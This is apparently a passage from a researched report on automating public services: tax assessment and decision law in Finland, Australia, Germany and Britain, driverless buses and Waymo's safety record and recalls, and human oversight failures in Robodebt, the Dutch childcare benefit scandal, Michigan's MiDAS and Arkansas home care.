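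Human checking is also imperfect. Kube (2021), in *Steuer 4.0*, notes that officials often have less than 20 minutes for an employee's return. In *Verluste bei Einkünften aus Kapitalvermögen* (2025), the Rechnungshof Baden-Württemberg reports that auditors examined 583 tax cases involving investment losses and objected to 31 per cent of the assessments. In 78 instances the treatment was plainly wrong, and in 138 the tax office had accepted a loss without investigating it properly. Investment losses are a difficult area, so the error rate for ordinary returns is probably much lower.

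### A worked example with invented figures

In an example with invented figures, a tax authority receives a million returns and its filter clears 40 per cent of them for automatic billing. Half of the wrong bills are too high and half are too low. One in ten overcharged taxpayers objects, and every objection succeeds.

| | Automated | Handled by officials | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns | 400,000 | 600,000 | 1,000,000 |
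| Share of bills that are wrong | 1% | 3% | 2.2% |
| Wrong bills | 4,000 | 18,000 | 22,000 |
| Bills that are too high | 2,000 | 9,000 | 11,000 |
| Errors found through objections | 200 | 900 | 1,100 |
| Errors that remain | 3,800 | 17,100 | 20,900 |

The software seems three times as accurate as the officials, but it handles the easy returns. The authority cannot tell from this comparison which would do better on the same return.

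Objections reveal only 5 per cent of the errors, because most overcharged people do not object and undercharged people have no reason to. An authority that relied on objections would count 200 errors in 400,000 automated bills and could report an error rate of 0.05 per cent, when the true rate is 1 per cent.

Suppose that officials fully check 4,000 of the cleared returns, chosen at random. They should find about 40 errors, far fewer than the objections revealed, but they will have a good estimate of the true error rate. The check may also reveal a shared fault. If 3,000 of the 4,000 automated errors come from a program that misreads a new allowance, for example, about 30 of the 40 will too, and the authority can then correct all 3,000.

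Raising the automated share to 60 per cent would spare officials another 200,000 returns. At 20 minutes each, that would save nearly 67,000 hours, or about a year's work for 42 people. Whether the authority's bills become more accurate depends on how well the software handles these harder returns, and on whether the 42 people move to difficult cases or lose their jobs.

### Finland's search for a responsible official

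Finnish tax authorities had automated their work on a large scale before any law stated precisely enough when software could decide a tax case or which official would then be responsible. In November 2019 Maija Sakslin, a deputy parliamentary ombudsman, found that automated tax decisions did not meet constitutional requirements. Finland's constitution requires any use of public power to be based on an act of parliament, guarantees good administration and makes officials personally responsible for the lawfulness of what they do.

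The Constitutional Law Committee, which checks bills against the constitution, had a similar concern about plans to automate immigration decisions. In Finland, a person whose rights an official has violated can demand that the official be punished, as well as claim damages. If no official decides a case, the person has no official to hold responsible in this way. A law could make the head of the agency responsible, but one person cannot be personally at fault, in any ordinary sense, for millions of decisions. The committee wanted general legislation on automation, which took effect on 1 May 2023.

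The new rules let an agency automate a decision if the case needs no individual judgement, or if a person has already dealt with the part that does. The software must follow rules that people have written in advance based on the law, which excludes systems that learn their own criteria from data. The agency must tell people when a decision about them was automated, and anyone who disagrees must generally be able to have a human reconsider it for free.

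Officials are responsible for the system rather than for each individual case. Before an agency uses an automated procedure, it must formally approve its use and document the rules, the tests and the people responsible for them. An official who approves a faulty rule or ignores a failed test can therefore be held to account.

This answer is convincing for faults in the design. The person who wrote or approved a rule can explain it, and because self-learning criteria are banned, they could have known what the software would do and can fairly be blamed. The answer works less well for a single wrong bill. If an employer reports the wrong wage and every official involved has worked carefully, the taxpayer has been wronged without anyone being at fault. An official can reconsider and correct her bill, which is probably enough when the harm is a sum of money. It would not satisfy people who think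 a person must consider a case before the state acts on it, as Engin and colleagues do for the gravest decisions.

Riikka Koulu and Terhi Esko studied how the law came about and found that citizens' views were missing from the drafting. This may have influenced what the law protects. Constitutional lawyers wanted to know which official would be liable, while a taxpayer who doesn't understand a bill may care more about getting an explanation and reaching someone by phone.

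### A letter that was not a decision

Australian courts faced the opposite problem when the tax office disowned a computer-generated letter. Pintarich, a taxpayer with a large debt, had asked the office to waive the interest. In December 2014 the office sent him a letter in which it agreed to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, described as including interest. He borrowed money and paid on time, but the office later told him that he still owed interest. An official had entered some details into a template for bulk letters without checking the text it produced.

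In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Full Federal Court held by two to one that the letter did not contain a decision to waive the interest. The majority reasoned that a decision requires a person to reach a conclusion in their mind and then express it, and the official had never concluded that the office should waive the interest. Justice Kerr dissented because he thought that automated systems were changing what counts as a decision, and that an authority should not be able to go back on something it had issued in the form of a decision. The High Court refused Pintarich permission to appeal.

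The majority had a point about mistakes, since a misprinted letter should not always cost the public hundreds of thousands of dollars. But Pintarich could not have known what the official was thinking. If courts applied the same reasoning to fully automated decisions, a refusal that no official had considered might not count as a decision either, and the person refused could struggle to challenge it in court. The state could then keep or abandon its computer's output as it pleased.

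Legislation can close this gap. Where Australian migration and social security statutes allow a computer to be used, they treat its output as the responsible official's decision. Section 35a confirms that German law does not require an official's intention for a decision to be valid. Daly recounts that in *Rogers*, Britain's Upper Tribunal accepted, without a new law, that computers could take steps which the tax statutes assigned to an "officer". Parliament then removed any doubt with section 103 of the Finance Act 2020, under which a computer may do anything the law requires of the tax authority, including opening an audit.

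Rules of this kind make the state responsible for what its machines do, but they also let it use them more widely. The British section contains no explicit safeguards, although some audits can go back 20 years.

### What AI does to the rule of law in taxation

Daly objects that lawyers write about AI mainly as a threat to the rule of law. The rule of law, on what he calls a thin account, requires rules clear enough to guide people, officials who apply those rules as written, and courts where people can hold officials accountable. A thicker account also requires limits on the state, through narrow powers, safeguards and deadlines after which it must leave people alone. Daly thinks AI could help tax authorities meet each of these demands better than they do now.

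Daly's first example concerns applying the law as written, which does not happen when some people pay tax and others evade it. Britain's tax authority uses a system called CONNECT, which holds about 55 billion items of data and reportedly prompts 90 per cent of its investigations. The gap between tax owed and tax paid fell from 7.5 per cent in 2005–06 to 4.7 per cent in 2018–19. But CONNECT only began in 2010, and the authority says little about it, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the fall it caused. Daly attributes the link between the two to other people's speculation.

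AI could also help people understand their tax duties. Spain's chatbot for questions about value added tax cut email traffic by 90 per cent, but while some users presumably got an answer, others may have given up, and the figure doesn't distinguish between them. Daly accepts that chatbots based on language models will sometimes state falsehoods with confidence, and suggests that the law could bind the tax authority to what its chatbot tells people. If Australia had applied such a rule to computer-generated letters, Pintarich might have kept the deal in his letter.

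Daly's most original proposal is a letter that explains why the authority has opened a fraud audit. Software would set out the legal meaning of fraud, the factors that counted against the taxpayer and the weight of each. With a complex model, this explanation is reconstructed afterwards, and nobody can be sure it gives the true reason. Daly replies that the same is true of people, since an inspector who dislikes a taxpayer can also give respectable reasons, and a court discovers the real ones only imperfectly, long after the event. A letter sent at the start would at least give the taxpayer something to dispute.

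The proposal conflicts with tax authorities' desire for secrecy. Germany, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Britain all keep their filters largely hidden, which Daly thinks fails to meet even the thin account. He thinks the secrecy is probably unnecessary, because people cannot easily change their home or nationality to escape an audit. Britain already discloses the basic risk factors for large businesses, apparently without harm.

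That argument is stronger for some factors than for others. If a filter accepted work expenses below €500 without review, publishing the limit would lead many taxpayers to claim €499. An authority could solve this by publishing the kinds of information the filter uses and keeping the thresholds secret. Taxpayers would then learn whether the filter considers their nationality, but not how large a false claim could be without triggering a review.

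Daly also describes what happens when a filter makes mistakes, as every predictive model does. A tax authority would usually rather audit some honest people than miss dishonest ones, which is tolerable if a flag leads only to questions from an official. But in Poland, a system for detecting value added tax fraud could lead to a 72-hour freeze on a company's bank account, which the authorities could extend to three months. A healthy business that cannot pay its suppliers for that long may fail before it is cleared. Daly proposes that a person confirm that action is justified before any consequence follows.

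Cash registers in Slovakia report each sale to the tax authority, which ran the data through an algorithm to choose whom to audit. The country's Constitutional Court found that the law allowed the authority to collect the data but not to process it this way, and that the law lacked effective safeguards against abuse and error.

Daly's last demand is that disputes should end. He argues that because software can spot problems sooner, legislators could give tax authorities less time to reopen old returns. The countries he examines have not done so, which means taxpayers there have not benefited from faster detection in this way. In 2020 Germany extended its time limit for suspected fraud.

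### How far each kind of tax work is automated

A tax authority can automate one of its tasks without automating the others. The table describes the general position in 2026, though countries differ.

| Task | What software does | What officials still do |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating tax | Nearly all the arithmetic, even when an official handles the return | Establish disputed facts and interpret vague terms |
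| Selecting returns for checks | Scores returns and, in some countries, opens audits | Add cases of their own and carry out most audits |
| Estimating values or income | Values property or finds undeclared buildings in some countries | Estimate the income of people who file no return, and settle disputes |
| Penalising | Applies fixed charges for lateness | Decide penalties that depend on fault, and pursue fraud |
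| Granting relief | Calculates interest and instalments | Decide whether to waive or postpone a debt |
| Seizing assets | Flags debts and sends orders electronically | Usually decide whether to seize |

Calculating tax is the oldest and least controversial form of automation in tax assessment. Machine learning has spread furthest in selecting cases to examine. Daly cites a 2022 OECD study of 58 tax administrations, about 52 of which used AI to help find risks or hidden assets. China has gone further with simple returns, which it reviews using data matching and machine learning. This cut officials' workload by 90 per cent.

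Denmark uses automated estimation to value homes, and France has used machine learning to outline buildings in aerial photographs and compare them with the tax authority's records. Whether a property has an undeclared swimming pool is a question of fact, but a program can mistake a blue tarpaulin for a pool, so the owner needs a chance to reply before the bill arrives.

As with other tax decisions, some penalties follow a fixed rule while others require judgment. A machine can apply the surcharge for a late return, which German law in many cases fixes at 0.25 per cent of the outstanding tax for each month, with a minimum of €25. Deciding whether someone evaded tax on purpose requires evidence about their state of mind, which AI now helps officials to search for. According to dpa-AFX's *NRW nutzt eigene KI für Finanzermittlungen* (2026), North Rhine-Westphalia has built a system to evaluate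 digital material in its investigations and describes it as the first of its kind in Germany.

Relief has changed least, because the law usually leaves officials a choice. Seizure may change soon. A May 2026 draft of Germany's annual tax bill, which Table.Briefings (2026) published, set aside money for seizing bank accounts electronically. An official can still decide whether to seize, but once the order needs no paper or postage, that decision is the only step left that slows the process.

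Tax offices mostly use language models for background work. Those in Baden-Württemberg use AI to search for legal information and to summarise or translate public material, without giving it personal data. Tax authorities are also starting to use AI agents in similar roles. The US Internal Revenue Service began introducing agents from Salesforce, a software company, in late 2025, including in its appeals office. Salesforce said the agents would not make final decisions. However, an agent that summarises an appeal still influences the outcome if the official reads only the summary, because the official won't see any argument it leaves out, even the taxpayer's best one.

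## What driverless buses and cars show about delegating a public service

Objections and court cases reveal some of the errors in automated tax bills. The evidence on driverless vehicles comes mostly from crash reports, and far more of it concerns cars than buses.

SAE International, an engineering association, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Up to level 2, a person drives and software helps. At level 3, the software drives in certain conditions, but a person must take over when alerted. A level 4 vehicle needs nobody ready to take over, because it can bring itself to a safe stop if something goes wrong. A level 5 vehicle could drive anywhere a person can, and none exists. A bus with no driver on board therefore has to reach level 4.

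Level 4 vehicles work only within an *operational design domain*, the places and conditions their makers designed them for, such as certain streets in reasonable weather. Kizilirmak (2026) explains in *Robotaxis in Deutschland* that a robotaxi company's software checks the route and the weather against this domain before accepting a trip. A taxi company can turn customers away when it snows, but a bus operator with a published timetable needs human drivers in reserve so that passengers aren't left at the stop.

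People also supervise these vehicles remotely. German law requires a human "technical supervisor". If a delivery van blocks the lane and the bus can pass only by crossing a solid line, the bus stops and proposes the manoeuvre. The supervisor checks the camera pictures before approving it, and the bus does the steering. The supervisor can also order the bus to stop, but does not have to watch it constantly and could not react in time if a child ran into the road.

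### Where driverless buses run at the end of 2026

Robotaxis now run routinely without a driver in some cities, while most "driverless" buses still have one. Kizilirmak counts more than 8,000 robotaxis in commercial service in over 20 American and Chinese cities. German services are mostly still pilots, partly because an operator needs separate approvals for the vehicle, its operating area, its registration and carrying passengers.

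In November 2026, Munich began carrying passengers on a self-driving electric city bus made by MAN. Busworld Europe's *MAN automates eBus for pilot operation in Munich* describes a pilot for a closed group of users with a safety driver on board, although news reports announced a bus without a driver. The city had planned to start in 2025, and the federal government is contributing about €13 million to the wider project, according to electrive's *MAN and MVG prepare pilot operation for autonomous electric bus* (2026).

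Hamburg has a larger trial, for which Volkswagen's subsidiary Moia planned up to ten self-driving minibuses. Popa (2026) reported in *Volkswagen enters the robotaxi race with a shared shuttle service in Hamburg* that the rides are free and safety operators travel on board. At the launch in July, only selected residents who had registered in advance could book. Neither city's trial therefore shows whether a bus can serve the paying public without staff. Kugoth (2026) reports in *Autonomes Fahren im ÖPNV* that converted Hyundai cars already run without a safety driver in the Estonian capital, Tallinn, and that the Berlin company that converts them plans to pilot on-call buses in two German states.

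Schemes elsewhere have been small or slow, or have kept staff on board. In 2023 the Japanese town of Eiheiji began running driverless electric carts along two kilometres of former railway, at up to 12 kilometres an hour. It suspended the service for several months after a cart touched a parked bicycle. The Norwegian city of Stavanger put a self-driving bus on a public route in 2022, with a safety driver. Guangzhou and other Chinese cities have tried self-driving minibuses. Jacksonville, Florida, opened a service in 2025 with 14 self-driving vans, each with an attendant.

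Several early trials of driverless buses have ended. PostBus, Switzerland's largest bus operator, began running two shuttles in the town of Sion in 2016, always with an attendant, and later ended the trial. In Scotland, five full-sized buses drove themselves across the Forth Road Bridge from May 2023 until February 2025, when the operator, Stagecoach, closed the route because too few people used it. The Scottish buses could handle the road, but passengers gained little from automation, and Stagecoach paid both a safety driver and a second member of staff to travel on each bus.

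### Waymo's record on city streets

The best safety evidence comes from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that they had 82 per cent fewer crashes involving an injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 182 instead of 1,023. It also calculates that they had 95 per cent fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, or about 3 instead of 58.

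The comparison has four steps:

1. Waymo counts its injury crashes, whoever was at fault, from reports that the federal road safety regulator requires.
2. It takes police records of crashes involving human-driven passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaves out freeways, and divides by the miles people drove.
3. It raises the human injury rate, because police never hear about an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes.
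4. It gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes.

The third step relies on a national estimate that may not fit these cities. Without it, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent.

The human drivers in the comparison include drunk and distracted ones, and some have old cars with few safety features. To address the age of the cars, Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, conducted with the reinsurer Swiss Re. Waymo had 90 per cent fewer injury claims even when compared with cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The crash comparison does not adjust for the time of day, and none of the five areas gets much snow. According to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), the cars also drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance.

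Waymo has an interest in the result, but it publishes the underlying data, and academic journals have reviewed the method. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than people. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* attributes 64 crashes serious enough for a police report to the cars over about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars are very probably much safer than the average driver on the city streets where they operate.

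### The freeway ban and the recalls

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction area on US Route 101, a freeway in California. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard", according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo also stopped using freeways in other states.

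Waymo had already recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June after more than a dozen similar incidents (Miller, 2026, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*), but the problem returned. The November recall covers 4,488 vehicles and lists eleven closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none of which injured anyone. Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy at the end of November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

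Another recall that month concerned junctions where police direct traffic by hand. A Waymo car had been obeying an officer's signals until something blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo had already updated the software by 6 November. Federal regulators are also examining why Waymo cars passed stopped school buses, mostly after an update meant to prevent this. They are also investigating a January incident in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school.

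None of this contradicts the 82 per cent figure, which leaves out freeways and counts only crashes that injured someone. A car that drives past road workers without hitting them does not affect it. A city that wants to automate its buses should therefore ask for records of traffic violations and near misses as well as injuries.

The recalls also show that a flaw in shared software can affect a whole fleet, whereas a driver who misreads a row of cones endangers only the people on one road. A regulator can keep every car off the freeways until the company fixes the flaw. For a robotaxi company, that means longer trips on city streets, but a city whose express buses all use the same software would have no express buses until human drivers could take over.

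### What car data cannot show about buses

Waymo requires its passengers to wear seat belts, but many bus passengers stand. A bus that brakes hard to avoid a cyclist may throw an elderly passenger to the floor. To match police records, Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its car, so its comparison would leave out a passenger who fell without a collision.

In February 2020 a self-driving shuttle in Columbus, Ohio, made an emergency stop at about seven miles an hour, and a passenger fell from a seat. The federal regulator then temporarily stopped shuttles of the same make from carrying passengers in ten states. Software that brakes for every possible obstacle could have very few collisions and still hurt many passengers. For a public service, the city as well as the manufacturer should decide how to balance the risk of collisions against the risk of injuries from sudden braking.

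Buses also differ from cars in size and weight, and their doors can trap people. Bus drivers are trained professionals who may well crash less often than the average motorist. Waymo has not compared its cars with taxi drivers because no suitable public data exist. A bus operator usually keeps records of its own drivers' mileage, collisions and passenger falls, so it could compare human and automated driving on the same route before removing the safety driver.

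### How many miles it takes to prove fewer deaths

Deaths matter most, but they are too rare to measure quickly. Suppose human driving causes *r* deaths per mile. If software were just as dangerous, the chance of it driving *n* miles without a death would be e^(−*rn*). Researchers usually want that chance to be at most 5 per cent before they conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that the software is safer. To meet that standard, the software must drive about 3/*r* miles without a death.

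Human drivers in the United States cause roughly 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that it is at least as safe, self-driving software would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two to about 580 million. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, popularized this calculation in 2016.

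Waymo's 271 million miles come close to the first of these figures, but Waymo accepts that it has not yet driven far enough to judge deaths separately. Its cars have been involved in fatal crashes, including one in January 2025 when a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles, among them an empty Waymo. The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for city streets because it includes rural roads and freeways.

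Buses would take far longer. Ten buses that each cover 40,000 miles a year would need almost 690 years to drive 275 million miles, and a fleet of 1,000 would need about seven. The manufacturer would update the software many times in those years, and after each update it would be unclear whether the earlier miles still counted.

Injury data can show whether driverless buses are safer much sooner than data on deaths can. If human bus drivers had injury crashes as often as the motorists in Waymo's comparison, a city could show that driverless buses have a lower rate by running ten of them for two years without an injury crash. Requiring statistical proof about deaths before a city may start is in effect a ban. A city that starts without that proof has to rely on injury data, simulations and closed-track tests.

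### What drivers do besides steering

In *Amid automation trend, here's why we still need bus drivers*, DiBartolomeo (2018), whose company works with American transport agencies on staff burnout, describes what bus drivers do besides driving. After a fire destroyed her home in Philadelphia, the city's transport agency sent a bus to shelter the victims, and its driver put them in touch with social services. She also describes a driver who walked a newly blind man across the street and another who called the police to protect an elderly passenger from a robber. For some older people who live alone, the driver's greeting may be their only conversation of the day.

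These stories are about the best drivers, and they do not show how often such things happen. But drivers do have these duties, and a city has to plan for each one.

| Duty | What could replace the driver | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Helping disabled passengers | An automatic ramp, level platforms and spoken announcements | Securing a wheelchair, or guiding someone who is lost |
| Keeping order | Cameras, an intercom and staff who travel between buses | Help may arrive after the assault is over |
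| Evacuating the bus | Doors that open in an emergency and instructions from the control room | Passengers who cannot walk, or a bus full of smoke |
| Deciding when to wait | Door sensors and a fixed waiting time | Seeing that a man with a walking frame needs another half minute |
| Dealing with illness or a lost child | A call to the control room, which sends an ambulance or the police | Someone has to notice and stay with the person |
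| Checking fares | Card readers and inspectors | Penalties, which an official may have to decide |

Most of the difficult cases require a person on the bus, but not necessarily one who can drive it. On London's Docklands Light Railway, computers have normally driven the trains since 1987, while a member of staff on board checks tickets, helps passengers and can take over the driving if necessary. An attendant who never has to watch the road could do more for passengers than a driver can.

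But an attendant on every bus would use up most of the money saved on drivers. Cities will be tempted to rely on the intercom, which works well for a commuter asking about a delay but not for a passenger having a stroke. They could put attendants only on school routes and late-night buses, but people with disabilities travel at all hours. In Kischel and Rodi's *Driving without a Driver* (2023), the German lawyer Eric Hilgendorf argues that transport must remain adequate for elderly and disabled people, and notes that many people still have no smartphone. A service that can be booked only through an app may exclude some elderly and disabled passengers even if its vehicles have ramps.

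### Who is responsible when nobody drives

Hilgendorf also argues that AI in transport must not leave gaps in liability or spread responsibility so thinly that nobody bears it. Germany, which in 2021 became the first country to pass a general law on driverless vehicles, mostly avoids this through an older rule that requires the vehicle's keeper, normally the bus operator, to compensate people the vehicle injures, even if nobody was at fault.

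If a driverless bus in Munich brakes for a plastic bag and a standing passenger breaks her hip, she can claim from the operator's insurer without learning anything about the software. For driverless operation, the law limits claims for deaths and injuries to €10 million per accident, twice the usual limit, and the limit is higher if a bus accident harms many passengers. The operator must also insure the technical supervisor, who is liable only for personal fault, such as approving a manoeuvre when a cyclist was clearly visible on the screen. After paying the passenger, the insurer can pursue the manufacturer if the braking system was defective.

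The United Kingdom reaches a similar result in a different way. Under a 2018 law, the insurer must pay when a vehicle that is driving itself causes an accident, and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also makes an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, responsible for how the vehicle drives. If no one in the vehicle is expected to take control, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The government planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027, with pilot services before then.

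The British law requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, a higher standard than the average driver in Waymo's comparison. Regulators can fine companies or suspend an authorisation. A company commits a crime if it hides safety information or gives false information, and its senior managers can be liable too. Operators of passenger services under the Act's permit scheme must also report on what they do for older and disabled people.

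The main difference is that German law singles out the person who supervises the vehicle, while British law places the main duties on organisations. The German supervisor gives passengers and police someone to speak to, but has little influence over how the bus brakes. The British approach puts more pressure on the people who control how it brakes, much as Finland holds officials responsible for automated tax systems rather than for individual tax bills. Either approach would serve an injured passenger better than an AI-run bus company with no owner and too little insurance.

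### Laws that would keep a human on board

American unions have asked legislators to require human operators. In 2023 California's legislature passed a bill, backed by the Teamsters union, that required a trained person in every self-driving vehicle weighing more than 10,000 pounds. The bill was aimed mainly at lorries but also covered vehicles that carry passengers, and a full-sized city bus weighs well over the limit. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because he thought regulators already had enough power to ensure safety, and he vetoed a similar bill in 2024. In 2025 members of Boston's city council proposed requiring a human safety operator in all self-driving vehicles, again with the Teamsters' support.

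California did adopt a milder law in 2023. A public transport agency must tell its workers' union well before it starts buying self-driving technology that would eliminate jobs. The agency must also negotiate over the effects, but the union cannot veto the change.

Unions argue that a person can handle situations the software has never encountered. The freeway incidents support this argument, since a competent driver would have recognised the closed lanes. But a general requirement for safety drivers would also apply on streets where Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers do. A safety driver helps most while a system is unproven. That is a reason to require one until the operator meets a published standard, and to require one again if the system later falls below it.

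DiBartolomeo cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that the United States could lose 25,000 driving jobs a month at the peak of the shift to driverless vehicles, although three-quarters of them would be in trucking. Where operators cannot recruit enough drivers, automation may fill vacancies before it replaces working drivers. Elsewhere, a 58-year-old driver who loses a secure public job may never find another as good.

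### What survives proof of greater safety

If a city has shown that its driverless buses injure fewer people than human drivers do, counting passengers who fall, then a passenger has only a weak claim to a human driver, even if she does not want to trust her life to a machine. A human driver would also expose cyclists and pedestrians to extra risk they never agreed to. And steering a bus exercises no coercive power over her, so the arguments for having a human judge or tax official do not apply.

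A disabled passenger has a much stronger claim. If she needs help to board and none is available, the city has not provided her with a public service, however safely the bus drives. Her right is to use the bus, and an attendant, a suitable ramp or help at the stop could satisfy it. Most of the arguments about order and company are likewise good reasons for staff on some routes, but their strength depends on what people would otherwise have. For a village with no evening service because the council cannot afford a driver, an unstaffed bus would be an improvement.

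Employment is the only one of these grounds that is a reason to keep the driver's own job, and it too still applies if driverless vehicles are proven safer. But if they are safer and the city keeps drivers only to protect their wages, more passengers and other road users will be injured. The city could instead use part of the savings from automation to retrain drivers as attendants or guarantee their pay until they retire, or it could automate only as fast as drivers leave.

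## Whether human oversight catches the errors of automated decisions

Most proposals for limiting automation rely on a person to notice and correct the machine's errors, such as an official who signs a draft or a reviewer who hears objections. A legal right to human review offers little protection if reviewers usually miss these errors or cannot correct them. Past automated decisions about benefits and debts give reason to worry about both problems, and the fullest evidence comes from Australia's Robodebt scheme.

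### How Robodebt created false debts

Australians' entitlement to benefits depends on what they earn each fortnight, but employers could report their pay to the tax office as a single annual total. For some years the Department of Human Services compared those totals with what recipients had declared, and its officials reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They checked each file, contacted the recipient and, if the discrepancy remained, asked the employer exactly what it had paid.

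Robodebt ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and replaced most of this work with software. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, later described the method in a report quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). The department told recipients to go online and explain any discrepancy. If a recipient did not reply, or simply confirmed the employer's total, the software divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given. In any fortnight when the average was high enough to reduce the recipient's benefit, the software recorded an overpayment, and the department demanded the money back.

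Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. In this simplified example, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$200 that fortnight.

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
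| Benefit she received | None claimed | A$500 |
| Benefit due on her real earnings | None claimed | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None claimed | A$100 |
| False overpayment | A$0 | A$400 |

She declared everything correctly and received what she was legally entitled to, yet averaging leaves her with a debt of 13 × A$400, or A$5,200. The department could add a 10 per cent penalty, bringing the debt to A$5,720. Averaging is reliable only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, analysed government data and found that almost no recipients with earnings had such a steady income, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*.

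### Who noticed, and why the debts continued

The expected savings depended on keeping officials out of the process. The department left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. Recipients had to document earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people made contact, so the department could have predicted that most debts would be calculated by averaging. By 27 January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

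In total, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The government took the money from later benefits and tax refunds, and sent debt collectors after people who did not respond.

People repeatedly found the central error, starting before the scheme existed. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that the method for calculating overpayments would not change. Members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals later cancelled debts because an average cannot prove what someone earned. The Department of Human Services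 corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients could not easily learn of them.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, also examined the scheme and concluded in April 2017 that the debts were accurate given the available information. The department's staff had contributed heavily to his report, which ministers then cited as proof that the scheme was lawful. In August 2018 an outside law firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible, but nobody acted on the advice. The government did not stop raising debts on averages alone until November 2019, after two recipients had gone to court and its own Solicitor-General had advised that it would lose the argument.

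The lawyers and tribunal members spotted the mistake in Robodebt but could not make the department stop, so the case is a poor example of people missing a machine's error.

### Responsibility and compensation

In July 2023, the Royal Commission found that Scott Morrison, who had taken the proposal to Cabinet as minister for social services, "allowed Cabinet to be misled" because he did not ask why the legal warning had disappeared. It also found that Alan Tudge, a later minister, had abused his power by using recipients' information in the media to discourage criticism. Both men rejected the findings.

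The courts' view of the officials changed as more documents emerged. In 2021 a judge approved a settlement of A$112 million, on top of refunds. He called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration" but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful. He preferred to assume a "stuff-up" rather than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then made public documents that supported a new claim that certain officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was.

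In June 2026 another judge approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reported that about 125,000 claimants will share A$475 million of it. Most can choose between a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, due by February 2027, and an individual assessment that may take until July 2028. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after someone close to them died, if a false debt contributed to the death. Because the settlement ended the case without a trial, no court has ruled on whether any official deliberately broke the law.

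### Three failures with different causes

People took part at every stage of the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, and officials and judges applied the rule that ruined parents whom a model had unfairly selected. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model to choose which benefit applications to check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. An official then examined the riskiest files without knowing why the model had selected them. If parents could not document part of their costs, officials often reclaimed the whole year's benefit, which could amount to tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court upheld this practice until October 2019, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

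Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency automated accusations of fraud with a system called MiDAS, which looked for inconsistencies in claims and sent questionnaires to the claimants. People who didn't answer in time, sometimes because the questionnaire had gone to an online account they no longer used, could be judged to have committed fraud and charged a penalty of up to four times the disputed benefit.

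In 2018, Robert Charette reported on the state's later review of these cases in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. The review found that 85 per cent of the 40,195 fraud findings the system had made alone were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of another 22,589 in which a person had played some part. The difference suggests that human involvement helped, although the two groups of cases may have differed. But an error rate of 44 per cent shows that human oversight was still inadequate.

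In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to decide how much home care disabled residents received, which nurses had previously decided. Calo and Citron recount that it cut an amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". Nearly half of the recipients were worse off, and some severely disabled people spent hours alone without food, medicine or access to a toilet. In court, officials admitted that they did not know how the system worked. The claimants' lawyers found errors that the officials and their suppliers had missed and, in many instances, lacked the expertise to find.

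The case illustrates Calo and Citron's argument that an agency weakens its claim to power when it lets software judge for it. Restoring a hearing or an appeal would not solve the problem, because the official hearing the appeal would know no more about the system than the official who lost in court. Calo and Citron think agencies can use technology, but should choose tools that add to their expertise.

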